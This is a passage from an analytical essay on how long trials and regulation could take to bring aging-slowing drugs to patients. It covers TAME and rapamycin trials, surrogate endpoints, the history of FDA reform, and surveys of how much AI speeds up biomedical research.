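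TAME's main outcome would be a composite endpoint, which counts a participant as soon as any one of several events happens. *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials* (Kritchevsky, Zamora and colleagues, 2025) lists these events as heart attacks and related emergencies, severe heart failure, most cancers, stroke, mild cognitive impairment or dementia, and death. The planners estimated that following 3,000 people for five years would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in this outcome.

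By the formula, detecting a 20% reduction takes about 630 events. The trial could reach that number in five years if roughly 5% of the controls had an event each year, which is plausible at this age. If the same trial counted only deaths, and everyone started at 70, it would last almost nine years. The composite endpoint therefore shortens the trial by about four years, but it changes what the trial can prove. Metformin could delay heart disease and cancer without lengthening life. Only 58% of the experts whom Kritchevsky and colleagues surveyed agreed that delaying many diseases with little in common except age would show that a drug had slowed aging.

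TAME has not started, although the FDA agreed that the composite endpoint would be acceptable. In September 2026, Austad and colleagues wrote that the cost, which they put at about $50 million, had so far kept the trial from beginning. Michigan Public's *A cheap drug may slow down aging* (2024) put the cost at $45 million to $70 million, of which the National Institute on Aging had set aside about $5 million. Metformin is an old generic drug, so no company stands to profit from a new use. If someone had funded the six-year trial when its supporters began campaigning nearly a decade ago, it would probably be over by now.

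Money could have prevented this delay, which has nothing to do with biology. The delay also had one benefit, because metformin now looks like a weaker candidate than it did, and Austad and colleagues suggest that researchers choosing today might prefer a drug like canagliflozin. In any trial this long, scientists may no longer favour the drug by the time the trial ends. If TAME began in early 2027, its results would arrive in 2033 at the earliest.

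### What completed human trials have measured

Completed trials of possible aging drugs are much smaller. The longest of these to test rapamycin in healthy people is PEARL, which staff at the company AgelessRx describe in *Influence of rapamycin on safety and healthspan metrics after one year* (Moel, Harinath and colleagues, 2025). Participants took a placebo, 5 mg or 10 mg of rapamycin once a week for 48 weeks, and 114 of them finished. They were aged 50 to 85, according to the review *Which Approach to Choose to Counteract Musculoskeletal Aging?*.

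Rapamycin did not change the main outcome, the amount of fat around the internal organs (p = 0.94). Women on 10 mg gained about 6 percentage points more lean tissue than women on placebo (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 11.5) and reported less pain, but only eight women took that dose. The team ran 16 tests on body composition alone, splitting the results by sex and by date, which is enough to expect about one positive result by chance. An aging clock showed no meaningful change in the 24 people who took that test.

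PEARL was also a weaker test of rapamycin than its doses suggest. Partway through, the team learned that the capsules, which a pharmacy had prepared for the trial, produced about a third of the blood level that the commercial drug does. The lack of an effect on fat is therefore not strong evidence against rapamycin at higher doses.

Other trials have been even smaller. *A Critical Review of the Evidence* reports that 14 older people took metformin for six weeks in the MILES trial, which found changes in gene activity in their muscle and fat. An earlier rapamycin trial had 25 participants. None of these trials could have shown an effect on survival. If PEARL's 114 participants had all been 70, about two would have died during the trial.

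UT San Antonio will lead a larger trial, VITAL-H, which will compare rapamycin, the diabetes drug dapagliflozin and the weight-loss drug semaglutide with a placebo in 726 people in their sixties. A US government agency, ARPA-H, is providing up to $38 million over five years. The researchers will measure "intrinsic capacity", a combined score for physical and mental function, and hope to persuade the FDA to accept it as an endpoint. With around 180 people on each treatment, the trial is also too small to measure survival.

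### Sicker or older participants

Researchers can shorten a trial by enrolling people who are closer to death. At the rates assumed above, people aged 86 have a yearly death rate of 8%, and a trial of 10,000 of them would detect the 10% drug in less than four years instead of 10.7. A drug that slows aging might do less for people that old, though the results in old mice are encouraging.

*The goal of geroscience is life extension* describes a related proposal from 2009. Researchers would give an aging drug to a large group of people who already have one age-related disease and see whether it also delays the others. Under the proposal, this would take a couple of years.

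Companies can also seek approval for one disease with a measurable outcome. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a doctor in California injected ER-100, a reprogramming treatment that the biologist David Sinclair helped invent, into the eye of a man with advanced glaucoma. An eye trial could show fairly soon whether patients see better. If they do, that would be the first good evidence that reprogramming can restore function in people, but the treatment would still have to reach the rest of the body safely before it could lengthen anyone's life.

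### Replacing deaths with a measurement

The biggest saving would come from a surrogate endpoint. If a drug moves a measurement by a fraction d of its normal spread (its standard deviation), the number of people needed in each group is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people per group, or 350 in all. The trial would need to last only as long as the measurement takes to change, perhaps a year. That is about 1/190 of the person-years in a trial of 10,000 people lasting six and a half years, so researchers could test dozens of drugs at once.

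Validating the measurement is the slow part. Kritchevsky and colleagues explain that researchers start with evidence that the measurement belongs to the same biological pathway as the outcome patients care about. The FDA then expects several trials to show that when a drug changes the measurement, it also changes the outcome, and that a larger change in one goes with a larger change in the other. Predicting the outcome is not enough, as the failure of drugs that raise HDL cholesterol showed.

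Bone density could meet this standard because companies had already run many trials that counted fractures. Aging has no such trials, and Kritchevsky and colleagues think a surrogate is unlikely to emerge until a randomized trial has shown that some treatment works. If researchers started several large survival trials on the day powerful AI arrived, the first results for drugs that slow aging would come about six and a half years later. For even one drug to benefit within Amodei's longer window, the FDA would then have to accept a surrogate in less than four years, a third of the time it took for bone density. A drug that quickly reversed aging would shorten this timeline a great deal, because it would provide the first proof of benefit within a year or two.

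Specialists are far from agreeing on what to measure. In the survey by Kritchevsky and colleagues, 94% of 31 experts said no single blood or fluid marker could serve as the main outcome of an aging trial. About a third favoured a panel of several markers, a third opposed it and a third were neutral. Measures of mobility, such as walking speed, had more support, with 65% considering them suitable as part of a main outcome. Walking speed has an advantage over a blood test because patients value being able to walk, so a drug that improved it would be worth having even if it did not lengthen life.

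Surrogates could help sooner in choosing which drugs to put through long trials, a use that needs no regulator's approval. Austad and colleagues suggest testing metformin, low-dose rapamycin and a drug like canagliflozin in healthy middle-aged adults for one year to see which produces the changes in blood chemistry seen in long-lived mice. Only that drug would go on to a long trial.

### Rare and late harms

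Healthy people would take an aging drug for decades, so researchers also have to look for harms that a short trial can miss. The Scientist's *The Translatability Gap* quotes Nathan Price of the Buck Institute, a center for aging research, who says that AI is speeding up analysis exponentially but not the ability to run safety trials.

Suppose a harm never occurs without the drug. If none of n people who take the drug suffer that harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Only 75 people completed PEARL on rapamycin, so a serious harm that none of them had could still affect up to about 1 user in 25. Austad and colleagues note that no one has established the safety of long-term rapamycin at any dose in healthy people.

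The five-month trial of the drug that halves the death rate would be much larger, with 5,000 people taking the drug. If the drug caused a rare liver failure in 1 user per 1,000 each year, there would be about two cases during the trial, with an 11% chance of none. If the liver failure began only after three years of use, the trial would miss it, and so would a five-month trial of a million people. A safety trial therefore needs a minimum number of years as well as a minimum number of people, and a larger benefit doesn't lower either minimum.

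Harms that resemble ordinary diseases are even harder to detect. If 15 in 1,000 participants would get cancer each year anyway and the drug raises this to 16, the hazard ratio is 1.067, and by the formula a trial would need about 7,500 cancers to detect the increase. Observing that many would take five years with 97,000 people, or almost half a century with 10,000.

Such a harm matters more when the person taking the drug is younger. At 70, halving a 2% death rate prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 people a year, which easily outweighs one extra cancer. At 46, the death rate on the same assumptions is 0.25%, so halving it prevents 1.25 deaths per 1,000. One extra cancer would offset much of that benefit, particularly if that type of cancer was usually fatal.

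Hormone treatment after menopause caused a late harm of this kind. Doctors once prescribed it partly in the hope of preventing heart disease and other problems of old age. The Women's Health Initiative gave combined hormones or a placebo to 16,608 women and stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of about five years. On average, roughly 8 more women per 10,000 got breast cancer each year on the hormones than on the placebo, but the excess was not visible in the first few years.

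Regulators approve most drugs for long-term use after trials of a few years or less, then watch for late harms. They could approve a powerful aging drug first for people over 70, for whom the benefit is largest and the risk of late harm matters least, and extend approval to younger people as safety data accumulate. Older patients might then get the drug within Amodei's window, but a healthy 40-year-old who wanted ten years of safety data would still have to wait that long.

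## What natural experiments say about drug regulation and speed

Regulators add to a drug's timeline by reviewing applications and by deciding which trials companies must run before applying. Researchers cannot randomly assign countries to strict or lax drug laws, so they mostly rely on natural experiments, in which the rules change for some products, countries or years but not others. These studies suggest that faster review can save months and that changing what companies have to prove can save years.

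### Review time and trial time

The FDA now decides on most new drugs in about a year or less. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* puts the median time from application to approval in fiscal year 2025 at 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones, which cover drugs that promise a major improvement. For novel drugs approved in 2024, Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* gives a median of 11.7 months.

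Trials take much longer than FDA review. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 8.3 years from the first human study to approval for drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. (IQVIA's median for 2025 is ten years.) Review makes up roughly a tenth of the 8.3 years, so if the FDA had approved every drug on the day the application arrived, patients would have got the typical one less than a year sooner.

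The kind of evidence the FDA requires makes a bigger difference. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate endpoint reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the company confirms the benefit later. Brown and colleagues found that drugs approved this way spent three fewer years in clinical development. Failing the first round of review was associated with a delay of 1.8 years. These are correlations, and accelerated approval mostly goes to drugs for diseases that already have a usable surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage.

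A company's experience with a disease also seems to speed up drug development. The cystic fibrosis drug elexacaftor went from its first human trial to approval in 1,043 days without accelerated approval. Its maker, Vertex, had already won approval for three other cystic fibrosis drugs, each of which took more than 2,000 days. No company has comparable experience with aging drugs.

### The 1962 efficacy law

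Until 1962, US companies had to show only that a new drug was safe. Congress then also required them to show in controlled studies that it worked. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman compared the years before and after the law. Companies had introduced about 42 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman's model, which he fitted to the earlier years using the size of the prescription market, predicted no such fall. He also found little sign that doctors wasted less money on useless drugs after the law. He concluded that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

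One objection is that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. Another is that it also fell in countries without the law. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had much looser rules at the time. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, the American law accounts for only about a factor of two.

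Peltzman also probably underrated the benefits. After 1962, the FDA had expert panels check drugs it had approved for safety alone, and it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Counting new drugs gives the loss of a useless product the same weight as the loss of a good one.

### Approval dates in different countries

In the early 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell named the delay in new drugs reaching Americans the "drug lag". Among new drugs introduced between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Wardell estimated that one of the drugs available only in Britain, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, so the delay also protected Americans from harm. The drug's maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

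The lag later reversed. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in 2012 that the FDA had taken a median of 322 days to review new drugs over the previous decade, compared with 366 days for the European regulator. Of the drugs that both approved, 64% reached American patients first.

### The user-fee law of 1992

Much of the improvement followed a 1992 law under which companies pay fees, the FDA hires more reviewers, and reviewers work to deadlines. Review time has since fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026). But trials lengthened from an average of 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018. *Pharmaceutical innovation in the 21st century* finds the same divergence in earlier data and attributes part of it to a growing share of cancer and brain drugs, which take longer to test.

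The evidence on safety is mixed. In 2014, Cassie Frank and colleagues found that 27 of every 100 drugs approved after the 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act got a serious new warning or left the market within 16 years, up from 21 of every 100 approved before it. Closer monitoring may explain some of the rise. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before an FDA review deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn for safety reasons, though FDA staff disputed the data.

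Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in the same year that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The second figure leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale, but the law still looks beneficial overall. The FDA can't repeat a speedup of that size, because it has already cut almost 17 months from its reviews and only about ten months remain.

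### Long trials and missing research

Required trials can also prevent research altogether. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, tested this by counting cancer trials registered between 1973 and 2011. Cancer trials usually have to show longer survival. One trial in men with advanced prostate cancer took 3 years, while another in men whose cancer had not spread took 18, because most of those men lived for a long time.

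| Patients | Alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer that has not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
| People without cancer (prevention) | No comparable figure | 523 |

To check whether early cancer is simply harder to study, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA accepts blood counts and similar measurements in place of survival. These blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and long survival did not reduce the number. If blood cancers attracted more research for other reasons, the fast-killing ones should also have had more trials than other fast-killing cancers, but they didn't.

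Private companies avoided long trials more than public funders did. Nearly all trials that lasted over 20 years and had a known sponsor received public money. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, so a long trial uses up most of the time in which a company can charge a high price, although US law gives back up to five years. Managers may also be too impatient. The study can't show which reason matters more, so nobody knows how much a longer patent would help.

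Budish and colleagues estimate that each year cut from the wait to bring a drug to market raises research investment by 7 to 23%. They also estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits. Aging drugs resemble cancer-prevention drugs in that healthy people take them and the benefit comes late. All six drugs approved to prevent cancer relied on a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials, and TAME still has neither an accepted surrogate nor enough public money.

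### Deregulated medical devices

The FDA has occasionally relaxed the rules for a type of medical device, which allows a cleaner comparison than a law that covers every drug. The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence, and approval costs a company about $75 million on average. For Class II, a company usually has to show that its device is equivalent to an existing one, which costs about $24 million. Most Class I devices need only registration.

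Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 types of device, including some soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II. Patents and new products rose by 140 to 337% relative to those for similar devices whose class did not change. The number of first-time companies rose sevenfold, though from only one every ten years per device type. Companies with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions the most. Serious injuries did not change consistently, but Rogers's preferred analysis suggests hospitalizations may have risen.

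Rogers also studied 56 device types that moved from Class II to Class I, and found that hospitalizations linked to them fell by 61 to 71%. Rogers attributes this to companies taking more care once they could no longer defend themselves in court by saying the FDA had cleared the product. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which responds to an earlier version of the paper, Fiedler points out that the FDA's injury database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, close to when many of these devices changed class. That makes comparisons of injuries before and after the change unreliable, but it doesn't affect the findings on patents and new companies.

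The first aging drug would be a poor candidate for this kind of reform. The FDA relaxed the rules for devices it had monitored for years, and Rogers finds that relaxing them too early can raise risk. The results would be more relevant to a later drug of a type whose harms doctors already knew.

### Harms that testing caught and missed

Thalidomide, a sedative sold in West Germany from 1957, caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Few of them were American, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking its maker for better safety data. The disaster led to the 1962 law, but Kelsey had acted under the older safety rules. The case is therefore a strong argument for safety review, but it provides little evidence about whether companies should have to prove that drugs work.

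The painkiller Vioxx is a more relevant warning for aging drugs. The FDA approved it in 1999 after a six-month review. Five years later, a trial of about 2,600 people found that it roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events, from 8 to 15 per 1,000 people a year. The difference became clear only after 18 months of use. By 2004, about 20 million Americans had taken the drug. A longer trial before approval would probably have caught the problem, whereas a longer review of the short trials might not have.

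Proof that a drug works matters too, because promising drugs often fail or do harm. Doctors once gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a placebo-controlled trial in the late 1980s, 7.7% of patients given the drugs died within about ten months, compared with 3.0% of those given a placebo. In 2017, the FDA published 22 cases in which a Phase III trial contradicted encouraging Phase II results. It chose the cases to make a point, so they don't show how common such reversals are.

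### How strict approval should be

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat modelled the trade-off in 2019. Their approach is to choose the standard of proof that minimizes expected harm, which in simplified form is:

expected harm = P(useless) × α × harm of approving a useless drug + P(works) × β × harm of rejecting a good one

Here α is the chance that a useless drug passes and β is the chance that a good one fails. For a trial of a given size, a lower α means a higher β. The usual standard sets α at 2.5%. In the model, the best α is about 24 to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, but only 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this measure, the FDA is too strict about some diseases and too lax about others.

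Aging doesn't clearly belong at either end, because a frail 85-year-old could reasonably accept weaker evidence than a healthy 45-year-old. Under the formula, AI could also shorten trials without any change in biology. If AI raised P(works), the probability that a drug works, the best standard would become less strict. Before relaxing the standard, regulators would need evidence that AI's predictions were good.

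Even a very lax statistical standard would shorten the wait only partly. In the earlier example, a trial of a drug that halves the yearly rise in the death rate needed 6.5 years with 10,000 people aged 70. With α at 25% and the same power, it would still need about 4.5 years.

### COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that regulators and companies can move much faster. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March, and the FDA authorized the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December.

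| Step | What happened in 2020 | Could an aging drug do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Animal tests | Ran alongside the first human trials | Partly |
| Trial phases | Companies merged or overlapped them | Yes |
| Manufacturing | Began before anyone knew the results | Yes, at a financial risk |
| Review | Regulators read data as they arrived | Yes |
| Dosing and immune response | Kept their full length, about five or six weeks | Depends on the drug |
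| Counting cases | Took weeks, because infection was common | Not if the trial counts deaths |
| Safety follow-up | A median of two months after the last dose | No, since people would take the drug for years |

The Covid-19 vaccine companies saved time mainly by doing several steps at once and removing gaps between them, not by making immunity develop faster. They could afford to do this because governments paid. The US programme alone cost more than $10 billion, about 200 times what the TAME trial needs. The eleven months also exclude the decades scientists had already spent on the technology the companies started with.

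High infection rates made the COVID-19 vaccine trials short. In Pfizer's main analysis, 162 people in the placebo group caught the disease, compared with 8 in the vaccine group. The researchers had counted cases for an average of about six and a half weeks per person. At a tenth of the infection rate, collecting the same number of cases would have taken about 15 months. US government scientists began testing a Zika vaccine in about 2,400 people in 2017, but the epidemic had faded, and too few people caught the virus to show whether the vaccine worked.

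A trial of an aging drug counts deaths among older people instead of infections. About 2% of 70-year-olds die in a year, while people in Pfizer's placebo group fell ill at a rate of about 7% a year. The treatments' effects differ even more, since the vaccine prevented 95% of cases within weeks, whereas a drug that slows aging hardly changes the death rate in its first year. The COVID-19 programme is therefore a poor model for an aging trial itself, though a good one for everything around it.

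### RECOVERY and Australia's notification scheme

Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for hospitalized COVID-19 patients, showed how quickly researchers can recruit. It enrolled its first patient nine days after the researchers drafted the protocol, and more than 11,000 within three months. Doctors in 176 hospitals filled in short online forms, a computer assigned treatments at random, and the team used national health records to find out who had died.

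By June 2020, the fast, simple RECOVERY trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%. It had also found that hydroxychloroquine didn't help, although the FDA had quickly authorized it for emergency use in March without such a trial.

Aging researchers could copy most of this design, since death registers cover healthy people too. If a trial recruited 10,000 people in three months instead of two years, it could show that a drug worked in about seven months instead of 16, provided the drug halved the death rate at once. For a drug that slows aging, the trial would also be close to a year shorter, but from a total of about seven and a half years. These figures somewhat overstate how quickly an aging trial could recruit, because RECOVERY's patients were already in hospital and had an urgent reason to join.

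Early trials have a different delay, because a company in the United States needs permission from both an ethics board and the FDA before it first gives a drug to people. In Australia, Teslo writes, an ethics committee reviews the science and safety, and the company then only notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop the trial. Australian sites can begin dosing about twice as fast as US sites, according to informal interviews that Teslo cites. This evidence is weak, and Australia also attracts small companies by refunding part of their research costs. The notification scheme plausibly saves some months before each early trial. It would help most with treatments such as cell reprogramming, where researchers may need several successive small human trials to find a safe dose.

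### US rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The FDA announced several faster routes during Marty Makary's time as commissioner, which ended in May 2026. Not all of them have lasted.

Prasad and Makary (2026) said in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the FDA would normally accept one good trial plus supporting evidence instead of two trials. This was a smaller change than it sounded, because the law had not required two trials since 1997 (Gibson Dunn, *One and Done*) and the FDA already approved many drugs for cancer and rare diseases with one (AJMC). Former FDA officials also criticized how the agency had made the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

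The status of the one-trial default is now unclear. Makary issued it in a journal article, and RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* reported a partial retreat from such policies in July. The 1997 law still lets the FDA accept a single trial when it chooses.

Aging drugs might not qualify for approval on a single trial. Prasad and Makary reserve the right to demand a second if a drug has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism" or affects only a surrogate outcome. A drug meant to delay many diseases at once could easily fall under that exception. Dropping the second trial would also save more money than time, because companies often run the two in parallel. If they put everyone into one trial, with 20,000 people instead of 10,000, the 6.5-year trial would take about 5.3 years. But a single trial protects less against chance, since a useless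 drug passes one trial 250 times in 10,000 and two trials only about 6 times.

Under Makary's priority voucher program, the FDA promised reviews in one to two months. RAPS's *DIA* reports that Peter Stein, who once ran the agency's Office of New Drugs, called that timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". McGovern's *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (2026) says the agency awarded 22 vouchers but none after Makary left. In November, The Cancer Letter's *FDA shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the agency was phasing the programme out, though the health department says the pilot continues. At best, a voucher would save an aging drug about 10 or 11 months.

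Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests in 2022, and in April 2025 the FDA published a plan to replace many of them with computer models and lab-grown human cells, beginning with antibody drugs. Formal safety tests take about a year, and the change would save only part of that because tests in cells also take time. For a drug that people take for decades, long animal studies may be the only early warning of cancer, so animal testing may be the wrong place to save time.

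Other changes concern rare diseases. In February 2026, the FDA proposed a route for treatments tailored to individual patients (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). In October, it announced a new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs (Jensen, *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, 2026). Neither is designed for a condition like aging, which everyone has.

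### How many years reform could remove

The table shows an estimated timeline for a drug that halves the yearly rise in the death rate, starting when a molecule is ready for formal safety tests. The figures for today use the typical duration of each step, with a survival trial of 10,000 people aged 70 as Phase III. Two years of recruitment delay the result by about one year, because early participants are already under observation while others are being recruited.

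The assumptions in both columns are rough guesses. In the cautious column, simpler permissions and shorter gaps take a year off the early trials. In the ambitious column, companies run early trials twice as fast, recruit as quickly as RECOVERY did, put 20,000 people into a single survival trial and get a decision within four months.

| Step | Today | Cautious reform | Ambitious reform |
|---|---|---|---|
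| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1.0 years | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Phases I and II, with gaps | 5.9 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Delay from recruitment | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Waiting for enough deaths | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Review | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Total | 15.7 | 13.7 | 9.1 |

Reform alone could therefore remove about two to six and a half years. The ambitious version of reform just fits inside the longer of Amodei's windows, provided that a good molecule already exists when powerful AI arrives and the first attempt succeeds. Some of the saving also requires money and better organization, which legal changes don't provide. Shorter trials might attract some of that money. If the estimate by Budish and colleagues holds for aging, removing even two years would raise research investment by 14 to 51%.

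Regulators could go further and approve the drug on an unproven surrogate, such as an aging clock, after a one-year trial. With the other ambitious reforms, it could go on sale in about five years. But nobody would yet know whether it lengthened life, and the survival trial would become harder to finish, because people on the placebo could buy the drug.

A drug that immediately halved the death rate would gain proportionally more from reform. Its survival trial would need only about five months of waiting, so today's path would take about 9.6 years and the ambitious one about 4.2. Regulators would probably want at least two years of safety data before healthy people took it, which would lengthen the ambitious path to almost six years.

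## Surveys and forecasts by scientists

Timelines like these depend on guesses about how much AI can speed up each step. Several teams have tried to improve these guesses by collecting measured speed-ups and asking working scientists what slows them down. Others have simply predicted a date for the result.

### The Vienna study

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the Medical University of Vienna, searched recent publications for cases in which AI or robots had sped up a research task by a stated amount. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* reports 20 such speedups from 16 publications. Most were either below 3 times or very large (above 10 times for physical work and above 50 times for cognitive work).

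An AI system wrote an encyclopedia-style article in 8 minutes, a job that takes human editors 10 to 40 hours. A robot chemist ran 688 experiments in 8 days, which would have taken a person almost a year at half a day each. The robot saved time mostly by handling 16 samples at once and running day and night. Publications also tend to report successes, as the team acknowledges.

The team considered a twofold speed-up realistic for the AI of 2025. For future AI that needs hardly any supervision, it assumed a 100-fold speed-up for cognitive tasks and a 25-fold speed-up for physical ones. It then applied these factors to an imaginary 36-month project, about the length of a PhD, using the same formula as in the 20-year example. The table gives the results in months.

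| Scenario | Cognitive work | Laboratory work | Fixed time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | 9 | 3 | 36 |
| AI of 2025 | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| Future AI, but no better robots | 0.2 | 9 | 3 | 12.2 |
| Future AI and robots | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.6 |

The project runs ten times faster in the last row than in the first, which is the speed-up Amodei forecasts. But three months of fixed time is realistic for cell experiments and too short for aging studies. With a three-year mouse lifespan study instead, the project would shrink from 69 months to about 37, less than a twofold gain. With a human survival trial of six and a half years, it would go only 1.4 times faster.

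The exact size of the large speedups hardly affects these slower projects. If future AI sped up cognitive work by 10 times instead of 100, and laboratory work by 5 times instead of 25, the mouse project would take 40 months instead of 37. The cell project, however, would take twice as long as in the table.

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated what would happen if scientists did the same research faster. They deliberately left out the possibility that AI replaces experiments with simulations, or chooses experiments so well that scientists need fewer. Amodei expects AI to do both, so the study can't refute his prediction.

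The team also questioned eight senior biomedical researchers who had led or coordinated papers in journals such as *Nature* and *Immunity*. Their projects had lasted 72 months on average, twice as long as the imaginary one. All seven who answered the question on experiment design thought the future speed-up was too high. Seven of the eight said the same about carrying out experiments, and seven about generating hypotheses. They found large gains more believable in paperwork, and four of the eight accepted the factor for writing up results. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would limit progress at least moderately.

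Eight respondents are too few to represent biomedical researchers. Their doubts about AI's hypotheses are now less justified than their doubts about experiments, because AI systems now propose ideas that work in the laboratory. One respondent objected that a study measuring an effect three months after treatment takes at least three months, and that objection still fully holds.

### What scientists notice in their own work

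Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that is like getting about 16% more done, far less than the doubling in the Vienna study. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

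About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection, over the past two years. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Weak-link models predict this pattern when it becomes easier to generate ideas but not to test them.

A growing backlog of ideas is a serious problem only if the ideas are good. Mihai Codreanu said in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that the team hadn't measured the quality of the ideas, though he suspects many are worth considering. He hopes AI will help scientists choose which to test. About half the respondents also said that AI encourages safer projects in their own work. That would be bad for aging research, where a new theory can contribute more than another drug based on an old one.

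The scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users, and they work in many fields besides biology. Many of the researchers behind the survey work for Google, which sells AI. Google has little commercial reason to exaggerate the bottlenecks, so the findings about them are more believable than those about hours saved. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) similarly calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

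*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports an OpenAI survey of 251 scientists who used a free ChatGPT plan for researchers. For the main question, the scientists imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and estimated how much sooner AI would bring it (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026).

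Almost all respondents expected some gain. About half expected the discovery three to six years sooner, which would make research roughly 1.4 to 2.5 times faster. Only 22% expected a gain of seven to ten years, and a tenfold speed-up would require nine. The respondents had applied for extra access to AI and then volunteered for a survey about it, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most scientists. Even so, few expected anything close to Amodei's rate, though the question didn't ask them to assume that powerful AI already exists.

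The same scientists estimated that their current work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts such figures because people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, for example, sixteen experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them by 19%. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help them.

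### How far death rates would have to fall

Demographers can also approach the forecast by asking how far death rates must fall for people to live much longer. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues did this in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), using data on deaths from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, along with Hong Kong and the United States. Gains in life expectancy had slowed in almost all of these places. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, they estimated that 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born there now will reach 100.

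A rough rule shows how steep the climb is. Since the risk of death doubles about every eight years of age, halving it at every age adds about eight years to life expectancy. The general formula is:

required cut in death rates = 1 − 2^(−years gained ÷ 8)

The table applies the rule to life expectancies of 82 for men and 88 for women, about the highest that any country has reached.

| Target life expectancy | Cut needed for men | Cut needed for women |
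|---|---|---|
| One year more than now | 8% | 8% |
| 90 | 50% | 16% |
| 100 | 79% | 65% |
| 150 | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The rule agrees fairly well with more careful calculations. In 1990, Olshansky and two colleagues estimated in *In search of Methuselah* that raising American life expectancy from about 75 to 85 would take a 55% fall in death rates, and the rule gives 58%. For Japanese men, the 2024 paper estimates that going from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% fall, according to Peter Attia MD. Its figure for women, 20.3% to go from 88 to 89, is much higher than the rule predicts. The two would match only if women's risk of death doubled every three years, so the figure may be for a gain of more than one year.

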